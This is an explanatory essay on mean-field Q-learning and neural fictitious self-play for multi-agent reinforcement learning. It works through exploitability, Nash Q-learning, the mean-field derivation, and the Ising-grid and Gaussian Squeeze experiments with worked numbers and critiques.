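# Mean-field Q-learning and neural fictitious self-play: how they scale equilibrium learning, and where they fall short

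## Why equilibria are hard to learn when a game grows

Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) are methods for training computer programs to play games against one another. Both use deep reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts a neural network to earn more. Both aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced NFSP and tested it on two-player poker. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) introduced MF-Q for large numbers of agents. Games here include practical problems such as network security, energy trading and traffic control, which Heinrich and Silver had in mind, and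 stock trading and bidding for online advertising, which Yang and colleagues mention.

Researchers could already learn equilibria in some small games using tabular methods, which store a separate value or probability for every state and action, without a neural network. These methods scale poorly to large games, and a game can become large in more than one way.

### Stochastic games and Q-learning

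The standard model of several agents acting over time is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step, all agents observe the current state and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Each agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one received now, for some γ between 0 and 1.

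With a single agent, this becomes the ordinary problem of reinforcement learning, and Q-learning solves it. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair (s, a) and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

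Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is a new estimate, and the update moves the old entry part of the way towards it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. With enough exploration and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the table converges to the values of the best possible policy. The proof assumes a stationary environment, in which taking a given action in a given state always has the same probability of each outcome.

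### Best responses and exploitability

When a game has more than one agent, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most when the behaviour of all the others is fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. We can use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how to measure the distance from a Nash equilibrium. The table gives player 1's payoff, and player 2 receives the opposite amount, so the game is zero-sum.

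| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while player 2 plays all three equally often. Player 2 would do better by always playing paper. Paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average payoff of +1/4, while rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4. Player 1 can't gain by changing strategy, because every action averages 0 against an opponent who plays all three equally often.

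Exploitability combines the two possible gains into one number. For two-player zero-sum games, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

exploitability = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is player 1's expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the policies under test, the maximum runs over every policy π₁′ that player 1 could switch to, and the minimum over every π₂′ for player 2. In the example the first term is 0 and the second is −1/4, so the exploitability is 1/8. (A paper that left out the division by two would report 1/4 for the same policies, so a figure means little without its definition.) If both players mix evenly, exploitability is 0 and they are at the game's only Nash equilibrium. If both always play rock, it is ½ [1 − (−1)] = 1, the worst possible score.

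In two-player zero-sum games, low exploitability is a guarantee, since all equilibria have the same value and no opponent can take more than the measured amount. In other games it is less informative. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-player game in which one pair of actions pays each player 1 and neither can gain more than 1 by switching. That pair looks close to equilibrium, but the game's only Nash equilibrium pays each player 100.

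Checking for an equilibrium is also hard in a large game, because it means holding the other agents' policies fixed and solving a full learning problem to find a best response for each agent in turn. This is one reason many experimenters report wins or rewards instead.

### Independent learners and the moving target

The cheapest way to bring Q-learning into a game is to ignore the problem. An independent learner runs single-agent Q-learning on its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its environment. With two agents, the odds of the next state, as agent 1 experiences them, are then

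P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

with the sum running over agent 2's actions a₂. The rules of the game, P, never change. Agent 2's policy π₂ does, because agent 2 is learning too, and so agent 1's environment shifts underneath it. In rock-paper-scissors, if player 2 happens to favour scissors, player 1's entry for rock climbs towards 1 and player 1 starts to play rock. Player 2 then learns to play paper, and the same entry falls towards −1. Each value was about right when the agent learned it and out of date once the other had reacted. This is the moving-target problem, and it removes the stationarity on which the convergence proof for Q-learning rests.

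Even if the target were stationary, Q-learning would have a second defect, which is that it ends in a deterministic policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. This is enough for a lone agent, because a single-agent problem of this type always has a deterministic optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, however, every deterministic policy is maximally exploitable. Heinrich and Silver make the same objection to deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, because games with hidden information generally call for randomised play.

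Michael Littman's 1994 soccer experiment, which Albrecht and colleagues retell, shows that a policy can do well against one opponent and still be easy to exploit. Two agents play on a four-by-five grid and score by carrying the ball into the other's goal. Littman trained one policy with independent Q-learning and another with minimax Q-learning, which prepares for a worst-case opponent, for a million steps each. Against an opponent with hand-written rules, the independent learner won 76.3 percent of its games and the minimax learner 53.7 percent. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax learner won 37.5 percent of its games against its challenger, short of the 50 percent that a fully converged policy would reach, and the independent learner lost every game.

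Independent learning can still work, though. In a test by Albrecht and colleagues, two agents gathered items on a grid and had to cooperate to collect one of them. Independent learners found the optimal plan sooner than a single central program that chose both agents' actions, because each learner had 6 actions to explore in a state, while the central program had 36 combinations. The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents learning rules that need no coordination between agents and provably converge in zero-sum stochastic games. These rules are specially designed, and plain Q-learning has no such general guarantee. Independent learners often perform well enough in practice to remain a serious baseline for newer methods.

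### Nash Q-learning

The principled alternative is to index the Q-table by every agent's action. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) does this for games in which the agents' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. Each entry has the form Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and there is one table for each of the n agents. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998) had already described the two-player version, in which a learner keeps its own table and an estimate of the other player's.

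For any one state, these entries form payoff tables like the one for rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call the resulting one-shot game a stage game. Nash Q-learning alternates between two operations. It solves the stage game for a Nash equilibrium, then uses the value of that equilibrium to update the tables:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [ rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′) ]

Nashᵢ(s′) is the payoff agent i expects in the equilibrium of the next state's stage game. It replaces the maximum used in single-agent Q-learning. If γ is 0.9, agent 1 has just received a reward of 1, and the next stage game's equilibrium is worth 10 to it, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. To make this update, a learner must see every agent's actions and rewards.

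Hu and Wellman proved that the procedure converges, but only under strict conditions on the stage games that arise during learning. Either every stage game must have an outcome that gives all agents their highest possible payoffs at once, or every stage game must have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which any agent that deviates makes the others better off. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, thought that a game was extremely unlikely to meet these conditions throughout learning, and that this would be hard to check beforehand. They also objected that when a stage game has several equilibria, agents need outside help to settle on the same one.

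Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that the second objection is more serious in practice. They used a pair of two-player grid games, and the stage games in both violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Even so, agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash Q-learning than with single-agent Q-learning.

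### More agents, or more hidden information

Two players is also where Nash Q-learning is comfortable. Give every agent five actions, and count the entries that a single state requires:

| Agents | Joint actions (one agent's table) | All agents' tables together | Independent learners, all tables together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 98 million | 50 |
| 100 | about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | about 7.9 × 10⁷¹ | 500 |

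With a hundred agents, the table would need more entries for a single state than the Earth has atoms. Replacing it with a neural network saves storage, but the agents must still experience enough combinations of actions to learn their values, and the algorithm must still solve a stage game with a hundred players. Albrecht and colleagues report that no efficient algorithm is known for finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium in general games, and conclude that progress depends on exploiting special structure in particular types of game. Independent learners keep their tables small, but there are then a hundred moving targets instead of two.

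Hidden information makes a game grow in a different way. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so it acts on an information state, which is everything it knows: its own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. A policy has to cover every information state. In Texas hold'em, a player has two private cards and sees three shared ones after the first round of betting, which gives 1,326 × 19,600, or about 26 million, combinations before counting the bets. The game still has only two players, each with at most three choices: fold, call or raise.

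Hidden information alone can make a simple game large. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 20,000 ways to fill its nine squares with crosses, noughts and blanks. Rudolph and colleagues count about 6 million information states in a version where players cannot see each other's moves, and about 23 million if a player who tries an occupied square loses the turn. A learner also cannot solve each information state as a separate stage game, as Nash Q-learning does with each state, because the value of an information state depends on play elsewhere in the game. The value of a poker hand, for example, depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent would have bet with each possible hand.

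Yang and colleagues designed MF-Q to handle growth in the number of agents. Each agent tracks only the mean action of its neighbours, which is the share of them that took each available action, rather than what each neighbour does. Agents can observe one another's past actions and rewards, so the basic method does not deal with private information such as hidden cards. Heinrich and Silver designed NFSP to handle growth in the number of information states. It trains neural networks to carry out fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the others' past behaviour. They tested it on two-player zero-sum games. NFSP scales to large populations only when combined with a mean-field game, a model with infinitely many identical agents.

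The results of the two methods therefore cannot simply be ranked. MF-Q's good scores come from games with hundreds of agents and NFSP's low exploitability comes from poker, so neither result is evidence of how well a method handles both bluffing and many agents.

Four questions help in reading any experiment on either method. First, what did the method approximate? Averaging away the differences between neighbours loses different information from compressing millions of card situations into a network. Second, what kind of interaction did the experimenters assume: two opponents, a common goal, or many similar agents who each affect only those nearby? Third, what did they compare the method with? Beating independent learners is a weaker result than matching a tabular method known to reach equilibrium in the same game. Fourth, did anyone measure the distance from equilibrium? A policy can win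 often and still lose every time to an opponent trained to beat it, as Littman's soccer players showed.

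## Spins on a lattice: how mean-field Q-learning works

Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on three games, the simplest of which is based on the Ising model from physics. The model, which Ernst Ising published in 1925, represents a magnet in simplified form as a grid of small magnetic units called spins, each pointing up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so at low temperatures most of the spins line up. Heat makes them flip at random, and above a threshold called the Curie temperature the alignment breaks down.

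Calculating exactly how aligned the grid will be at a given temperature requires summing over every possible arrangement of spins. A 5 by 5 grid has 2²⁵ arrangements, or about 34 million, according to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of the field. The 20 by 20 grid that Yang and colleagues used has 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits.

They turned the magnet into a game by making each of the 400 spins an agent with two actions, up (+1) and down (−1). In every round each agent picks a direction and receives the reward

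r = (λ/2) · a · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

where a is its own action, a₁ to a₄ are the actions of its four nearest neighbours, and λ is a positive number that sets how much matching pays. (The full model also has an external magnetic field, which they set to zero.) If λ is 1, an agent earns 2 when all four neighbours match it, 1 when three do, 0 when two do, −1 when one does and −2 when none does. The agents do not know this formula and have to learn it from their rewards. Nothing carries over from one round to the next, so a Q-value has to predict only the immediate reward.

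An agent with a separate Q-value for every joint action would need 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. With MF-Q it needs ten.

### Replacing the neighbours with their average

MF-Q starts from the same object as Nash Q-learning, a Q-function that depends on everybody's actions. Yang and colleagues assume that this function splits into pairwise terms:

Q(s, a, all other actions) = (1/n) Σ Q(s, a, aₖ)

The sum runs over the agent's n neighbours, and each term depends only on the agent's own action a and one neighbour's action aₖ. The same function and weight apply to every neighbour. In the Ising game with λ = 1, the pairwise term is 2 · a · aₖ, so a matching neighbour contributes 2, an opposing neighbour contributes −2, and the average over four neighbours is the reward above. Agents further away are not in the sum and affect the agent only indirectly, as influence passes from neighbour to neighbour across the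 grid.

Mean-field Q-learning then writes each action as a one-hot encoding, a list with a single 1 that marks the chosen action. Up becomes (1, 0) and down becomes (0, 1). The mean action, ā, is the average of the neighbours' lists. If three neighbours point up and one points down, ā is (0.75, 0.25).

Each neighbour's action then equals the mean action plus a deviation, aₖ = ā + δₖ. In the example, the deviation is (0.25, −0.25) for each neighbour that points up and (−0.75, 0.75) for the one that points down. Taylor's theorem expresses a smooth function near a point through its value there, its slope and its curvature, and for one pairwise term it gives

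Q(s, a, aₖ) = Q(s, a, ā) + ∇Q(s, a, ā) · δₖ + ½ δₖ · ∇²Q(s, a, ãₖ) · δₖ

where ∇Q is the slope, ∇²Q is the curvature, and ãₖ is some point between ā and aₖ.

Now average this over the neighbours. The value Q(s, a, ā) is the same for all of them, so it stays as it is. The slope is also the same for all of them, because it belongs to the point ā, so the second term becomes that slope times the average deviation. Deviations from an average always sum to zero (here 3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0), and the second term vanishes. Only the curvature term is left over:

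Q(s, a, all other actions) = Q(s, a, ā) + (1/2n) Σ δₖ · ∇²Q(s, a, ãₖ) · δₖ

Yang and colleagues drop the last sum, the remainder. They show that if the slope of Q never changes faster than some constant M, each product in the sum lies between −2M and 2M, and they argue that the products for similar neighbours tend to cancel. That leaves Q(s, a, ā), so the agent in effect has a single virtual neighbour whose action is the average of the real neighbours' actions.

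### When the remainder is zero

This argument for dropping the remainder is not very strong. A bound of 2M is weak if M is large. The products cancel only if some are positive and some negative, and a function that curves upwards everywhere makes them all positive. With discrete actions, the deviations are also usually not small, although Yang and colleagues describe them as small fluctuations. When half the neighbours point up and half point down, the mean action lies midway between the two choices, so no neighbour's action is close to it. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the method to neighbours of different types, repeats the derivation and relates the size of the error to these deviations.

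For discrete actions there is a simpler argument, and it removes the error altogether. A neighbour only ever takes one of a fixed list of actions, so the pairwise term has a meaning only at those few points. Its values in between are a mathematical convenience, and anyone doing the derivation may choose them freely. The natural choice is to interpolate in a straight line:

Q(s, a, ā) = Σ (share of neighbours that took action d) × Q(s, a, d)

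with the sum running over the actions d. A linear function has no curvature, so the remainder is exactly zero. The formula does nothing more than group together the neighbours who did the same thing.

For an agent pointing up in the Ising game, an up neighbour is worth 2 and a down neighbour −2. If x is the share of neighbours pointing up, the straight line through −2 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1 is 4x − 2. With three of the four neighbours up, x is 0.75 and the line gives 1, which is the true average, (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4. The curve 4x² − 2 passes through the same two points but gives 0.25 at x = 0.75, so the remainder must be 0.75. That error comes entirely from the choice of curve, not from the game.

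So averaging introduces no error if the Q-function is an equal-weight sum of pairwise terms. The real assumption is that the Q-function has this form. This requires that neighbours be interchangeable, so that it makes no difference which of them took which action, and that one neighbour's effect not depend on what another does. A game in which an agent needs exactly two helpers to lift a box breaks the second requirement, because a second helper adds a great deal of value and a third adds none or reduces it.

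In practice MF-Q can handle the box. It learns Q(s, a, ā) directly from rewards, and the learned function need not be linear in ā. If the number of neighbours is fixed, the mean action also determines how many of them took each action. A table with a separate entry for every possible mean action can therefore store any payoff that depends on those counts, even if the payoff doesn't split into pairs. A pairwise sum is sufficient for the method to lose nothing, but not necessary.

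He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use the name action anonymity for the weaker condition that rewards and transitions depend on how many agents take each action, not on who they are. They argue that the pairwise form can cause significant error, and illustrate this with a simulated organisation whose members can act for themselves, for the group, or for a balance of the two. Part of each member's reward depends on the choices of the whole organisation. With four agents connected in a ring, the best joint action earned 13 in total. When each group reward was limited to a pair of connected agents, the calculation picked joint actions that earned only 12.

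Their larger experiments, with 27 to 100 agents in five network layouts, help locate the problem. They added the mean action to two existing deep learning algorithms and compared these with versions that used counts of the whole population's actions. With 100 agents, the count-based versions reached the best possible value, 11,910, in every layout. The mean-field versions also reached it when every agent was a neighbour of every other, but they got 9,960 in a circle, 9,450 on a lattice, 6,120 in a star and 6,000 in a tree. The mean-field versions did learn faster, needing about 43 percent fewer episodes on average. The fully connected result suggests that averaging did no damage by itself. The losses came when each agent averaged over a few neighbours while its reward depended on everybody.

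### How much smaller the problem becomes

Ten neighbours with five actions each have 9,765,625 possible joint actions but only 1,001 distinct mean actions, which is the number of ways to divide ten neighbours among five actions (14 choose 4). For example, the neighbours can split evenly, two to each action, in 113,400 ways, and MF-Q treats all of these as the same situation, with one shared entry. This helps with learning as well as storage, since experience with any one of these joint actions improves the estimate for all the others.

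The gap widens with more neighbours, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially and the number of mean actions only polynomially. A hundred neighbours still have about 4.6 million possible mean actions, which is a lot of table entries for each state. A neural network avoids the table by taking the mean action as an input. The mean action is five numbers, one for each action, however many neighbours there are, so the network does not have to grow with the population.

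In the Ising game, each agent has two actions and four neighbours. The neighbours have 16 joint actions but only five possible mean actions, so using the mean action cuts each agent's Q-table from 2 × 16 = 32 entries to 2 × 5 = 10. The saving is much larger for the whole grid, where 400 agents with a table each need 4,000 entries in total, while a single table over all their joint actions would need 2^400.

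### One round of learning

To use such a table, an agent first needs a mean action to look up. Finding one is circular, because the agent's best choice depends on what its neighbours do, and their best choices depend on what their own neighbours do, including the agent itself. Yang and colleagues get around this by iterating. Each agent picks an action in response to an old mean action, these picks give every agent a new mean action, and the process can repeat several times before the agents actually move. In the Ising experiment, Yang and colleagues simply used the mean action from the previous round. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the general method this way, with the previous step's mean action in the choice rule.

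That choice rule is the Boltzmann rule. An agent in state s that faces the mean action ā takes action a with probability

π(a | s, ā) = exp(Q(s, a, ā) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′, ā) / T)

where the sum runs over all its actions a′ and T is a number called the temperature. (Yang and colleagues write β for 1/T.) As the textbook chapter *Learning to Act* explains, a high temperature makes the agent choose all actions in almost equal amounts, and lowering it shifts the choice towards the action with the highest value. The table below shows the rule at work for one agent in the Ising game with λ = 1. The two middle columns hold the ten entries that the agent has to learn.

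| Neighbours pointing up | Mean action (up, down) | Value of up | Value of down | Chance of up at T = 1 | Chance of up at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | −1 | 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | −1 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 98% | 73% |

After all agents have acted, the program stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and mean actions in a memory called a replay buffer. It later draws random batches from the buffer, so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

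The last step is the update:

Q(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, ā) + α [ r + γ v(s′) ]

v(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′, ā′) Q(s′, a′, ā′)

Here v(s′) is the mean-field value of the next state, and ā′ is the mean action that the neighbours' current policies produce there (strictly, v is an expectation over the possible values of ā′). MF-Q uses the average Q-value under the agent's own Boltzmann policy, where Q-learning uses the maximum and Nash Q-learning uses the equilibrium value. If the next state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 8, then at T = 1 the agent takes the better one 88 percent of the time, and v is about 9.76. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 9.76, or about 9.8.

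This calculation takes little compute, because the agent only takes a weighted average over its own few actions and doesn't have to solve a stage game. Yang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium, under assumptions at least as strict as those Hu and Wellman needed for Nash Q-learning. When a neural network replaces the table, training reduces the squared difference between the network's Q(s, a, ā) and the new estimate r + γ v(s′). A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, supplies v(s′) so that the target does not jump with each update to the first.

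Yang and colleagues work through one update on a grid of 3 by 3 whose opposite edges join up, so that each of the nine agents has four neighbours. The rewards are those of the Ising game with λ = 1. The entry for pointing down when no neighbours point up stands at 0.82. The agent points down, all four neighbours do the same, and it earns 2.0. There is no next state, so the γ term drops out, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry becomes

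0.82 + 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.82) = 0.938

which they print as 0.93. (Their caption labels the entry "up", which must be a slip, because an agent pointing up would have earned −2.) Each further update of this kind closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The second brings the entry to about 1.04, and it takes 46 in all to get from 0.82 to within 0.01 of the true value, 2.

### The actor-critic variant

MF-Q has no separate representation of its policy, because it derives the policy from the Q-values each time it acts. Yang and colleagues also built a variant, mean-field actor-critic or MF-AC, with two networks. The critic learns Q(s, a, ā) with the same update as MF-Q. The actor is a network that takes the state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the actor's weights in the direction

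∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a, ā)

which raises the probability of an action more strongly the higher the critic values it.

An MF-AC agent needs its neighbours' mean action only during training, because its actor takes only the state as input, whereas an MF-Q agent needs it every time it acts. Yang and colleagues classify MF-AC as on-policy, meaning that it learns from its current policy's behaviour, although their pseudocode uses a replay buffer for both algorithms. They used only MF-Q for the Ising model.

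### The 20 by 20 grid

The code that Yang and colleagues published for the Ising experiment stores the Q-values in a table instead of a neural network, so the experiment tests the mean action separately from any error a network might introduce.

For comparison, they simulated the same grid with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, the standard tool for this problem. The simulation picks a spin at random and calculates how its energy would change if it flipped. It always accepts a flip that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy with a probability that falls with the size of the increase and rises with the temperature. At T = 1.2 and λ = 1, for example, a spin that matches three of its four neighbours flips with probability exp(−2/1.2), or about 0.19. After many steps, each arrangement appears as often as the physics predicts. MCMC needs the energy formula, whereas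 the learning agents had only their rewards.

The measure of success was the order parameter, the difference between the numbers of up and down spins divided by the total. It is 1 if all 400 spins agree, 0.5 if 300 point one way and 100 the other, and 0 if they split evenly. Spins that point at random rarely split exactly evenly, and 400 of them give about 0.04 on average.

Yang and colleagues plotted the order parameter against temperature, and the MF-Q and MCMC curves nearly coincided, though they gave no figure for the remaining gap. The Curie temperature was about 1.2 in both. Snapshots of the two grids also looked alike, with nearly all spins aligned at 0.9, patches of up and down at 1.2, and noise above that. They described this as the first solution of the Ising model by model-free reinforcement learning, which is learning without being given the rules of the environment. Lars Onsager's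 exact 1944 solution for an infinite grid provides an independent check, and it puts the Curie temperature at about 1.13 if λ was 1, as in the small example.

The match is close because the probability that a spin in a real magnet points up, given its neighbours, follows the same Boltzmann formula that the agents use to choose. The temperature affects the game only through this choice rule, since the rewards do not depend on it. Once its ten entries are correct, an agent that follows the rule at temperature T behaves just as a spin does at that temperature. Yang and colleagues started with a higher exploration temperature and lowered it during training, so the agents had time to learn the entries first.

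MCMC changes one spin at a time, while agents that respond to the previous round's mean action may all switch together. Burkardt notes in *ising 2d simulation*, a program for the same model, that if all cells update in a single cycle, there is a stable checkerboard pattern in which every cell flips forever. In MF-Q, each agent in this pattern would see four neighbours pointing the other way and switch to match them, but the neighbours would switch too. A checkerboard has an order parameter of 0, and the spins in Yang and colleagues' experiment stayed aligned at low temperatures, so their runs evidently did not get stuck in this pattern.

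The accuracy of the Q-values varied more with temperature than the order parameter suggests. MF-Q learned to predict its rewards well at a temperature of 0.8, but the mean squared error between the Q-values and the rewards was higher at 1.2, which Yang and colleagues attribute to randomness taking over at the phase change. The delay in the mean action probably explains much of the increase. An agent looks up its Q-value using the previous round's mean action, but its reward depends on what its neighbours do in the current round. If three neighbours pointed up in the last round and one of them has since flipped, an agent that points up earns 0 where the entry says 1. Neighbours seldom flip at 0.8, so the old mean action is nearly always still right, but at 1.2 it is often out of date. If agents used the current mean action, each entry would receive the same reward every time and the error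 would shrink to zero at any temperature.

### Why the Ising game is an easy test

The reward formula contains the neighbours' actions only as a sum. Dividing that sum by four gives the average spin, m, and the reward becomes

r = 2λ · a · m

An agent that knows m therefore knows everything about its neighbours that could affect its reward. The pairwise sum holds exactly, the weights are equal, and the remainder is zero. The agents also have no future to plan for, and their interests don't conflict, because two neighbours who match both gain. The experiment shows that agents can each learn ten numbers from their own rewards and that 400 such agents then settle into the right collective pattern. It does not test how MF-Q performs when the mean action leaves out something important.

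The test would be much harder with a small rule change: an agent earns 2 for matching its left-hand neighbour and −2 otherwise, whatever the other three neighbours do. When two neighbours point up and two point down, the mean action is (0.5, 0.5), whichever way the left-hand neighbour points. If that neighbour is equally likely to point up or down, the entry for pointing up settles near 0. The actual reward is always 2 or −2, and the agent could tell which by looking at that one neighbour.

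The Ising game is still in use. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) includes it among three benchmarks for planning with large populations, and defines its reward as an agent's own spin times the mean spin of its neighbours. The paper also uses MF-Q to generate the training data for its own method.

The match with MCMC also doesn't measure distance from a Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, an agent whose four neighbours all point up always points up. At T = 1.2, the Boltzmann rule makes it point down about 3 percent of the time, and an accurate simulation of a magnet has to include these mistakes. The order parameter doesn't identify equilibria, because it can be 0 at one equilibrium and 1 at another. If the left half of the grid points up and the right half points down, the order parameter is 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because every agent along the border still matches most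 of its neighbours and nobody gains by switching. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to point up, which gives an order parameter of 1 and a higher reward for the agents along the former border.

MCMC was also the only comparison in this experiment, and it would have been useful to see independent learners on the same grid. An independent learner tracks only the average reward for up and the average reward for down, so it responds to what its neighbours do on average over time and not to what they are doing now. In theory, with a small learning rate and λ = 1, a population of these agents should stay partly aligned up to a temperature of 2, well above the true transition.

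Physicists get the same answer from mean-field theory, in which each spin responds to the long-run average of its neighbours. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses the term in a similar sense. Its analysis of Q-learners on a network replaces each neighbour's probability of choosing an action with the population average, and treats the neighbours' choices as independent draws. MF-Q, despite its name, uses the actual average of a finite set of neighbours at a particular moment. (Mean-field games differ from both, since their average is a probability distribution over an infinite population.) On the Ising grid, responding to the neighbours' current states allows MF-Q to find the transition near 1.2 instead of near 2.

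## Gaussian Squeeze: up to 1,000 agents sharing one resource

In the Ising game, an agent's reward depended on four neighbours. In the Gaussian Squeeze, another of the three games on which Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q, it depends on everybody. Each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and all of them receive the same reward

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

where x is the total of their numbers. Yang and colleagues picture the agents as traffic controllers who each decide how many vehicles to send onto a main road. If they send too few, the road stands half empty, and if they send too many, it jams. The reward reaches its maximum of 423 when the total is 445. (The peak lies a little above 400 because the factor x favours larger totals.) As in the Ising game, nothing carries over from one round to the next.

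### Six methods, three population sizes

Yang and colleagues ran the game with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents and kept the same reward formula, so larger populations had to share the same resource. They compared MF-Q and MF-AC with four other methods. The first was the independent learner. The second, Frequency Maximum Q-value (FMQ), is an independent learner that raises the value of actions that have often produced good rewards, and the third, Rec-FMQ, is a later version that updates the reward frequencies recursively. The fourth was a multi-agent actor-critic (MAAC), a variant of the earlier MADDPG. Its central critic takes all the agents' actions as input during training, while each agent's actor still chooses alone.

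The Q-learning methods used one network for all agents, with an extra input identifying the agent, so two agents could prefer different numbers. MF-Q's network also received the mean action as input. To score a method, Yang and colleagues switched off learning and exploration and had every agent take the action to which it assigned the highest value.

With 100 agents, all six methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, only MF-Q and MF-AC learned. Both found a good allocation after a few iterations, MF-Q sooner than MF-AC.

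### What agents earn by picking at random

An agent that picks at random contributes 4.5 on average, which is enough to work out where an untrained population starts.

| Agents | Average total at random | Reward at that total | Average number needed for the best total | Best reward if all pick the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 423 | 4.45 | 400 (all pick 4) |
| 500 | 2,250 | about 10⁻³⁴ | 0.89 | 389 (all pick 1) |
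| 1,000 | 4,500 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.445 | 0.12 (all pick 1) |

When a hundred agents choose at random, their total is close to the value that gives the highest reward. The total typically varies by about 29 from round to round, but the average reward is still about 413, or 98 percent of the maximum, so doing well at this size is hardly evidence of learning.

With 500 agents, the reward exceeds 1 only if the total is below about 923. Random totals typically fall within about 64 of 2,250, so random play almost never earns such a reward. With 1,000 agents, the reward at a typical random total is so small that a 32-bit number, the usual format in neural networks, stores it as zero. Agents that begin by playing at random therefore have nothing to learn from, and FMQ's bonus for good rewards can't help until they receive one. As the last column shows, a thousand agents also can't succeed by all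 doing the same thing. They need a split such as about 445 picking 1 and the rest picking 0.

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues report that the Q-learners explored with the ε-greedy rule, in which an agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its highest-valued action. They don't give a value for ε or a schedule for lowering it, and they don't mention scaling the rewards. Scaling would have made little difference, because 10⁻³⁴ times any sensible constant is still negligible, but ε could matter a great deal. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the untrained network ranks 0 highest for all 500 agents. Exploration alone then produces a total of about 225, where the reward is 105. If the network ranks 1 highest, the total is about 675 and the reward is 102. If it ranks 2 highest, the total is about 1,125 and the reward is 0.002.

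The flat reward explains why every method succeeds at 100 agents and why learning is hard to start at 500, but not why the mean-field methods started learning and the others did not. MF-Q and the independent learner had the same kind of network, the same learning rate and the same reward, and differed mainly in MF-Q's use of the mean action. Both might have happened upon actions that earned a reward, since repeated rewards of zero lower an overrated action's value until another action overtakes it. The difference between them probably arose after that.

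### Noise from other agents' exploration

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration noise, the variation in an agent's reward caused by other agents' random choices. They took the idea from *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015). Colby and colleagues trained agents on the Gaussian Squeeze for 1,000 episodes with ε = 0.1, fixed their policies, and then replaced varying shares of the agents with random ones. The population did best when about 10 percent of agents acted randomly and worse when none did, because the agents had learned to rely on each other's random actions.

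Yang and colleagues' game could produce an extreme version of this. If 1,000 agents all favour 0 and explore with ε = 0.1, their random picks add up to about 450, and they earn about 395 on average. Without exploration, both the total and the reward are 0. Yang and colleagues evaluated their methods without exploration, so a baseline could have done well in training and still scored 0.

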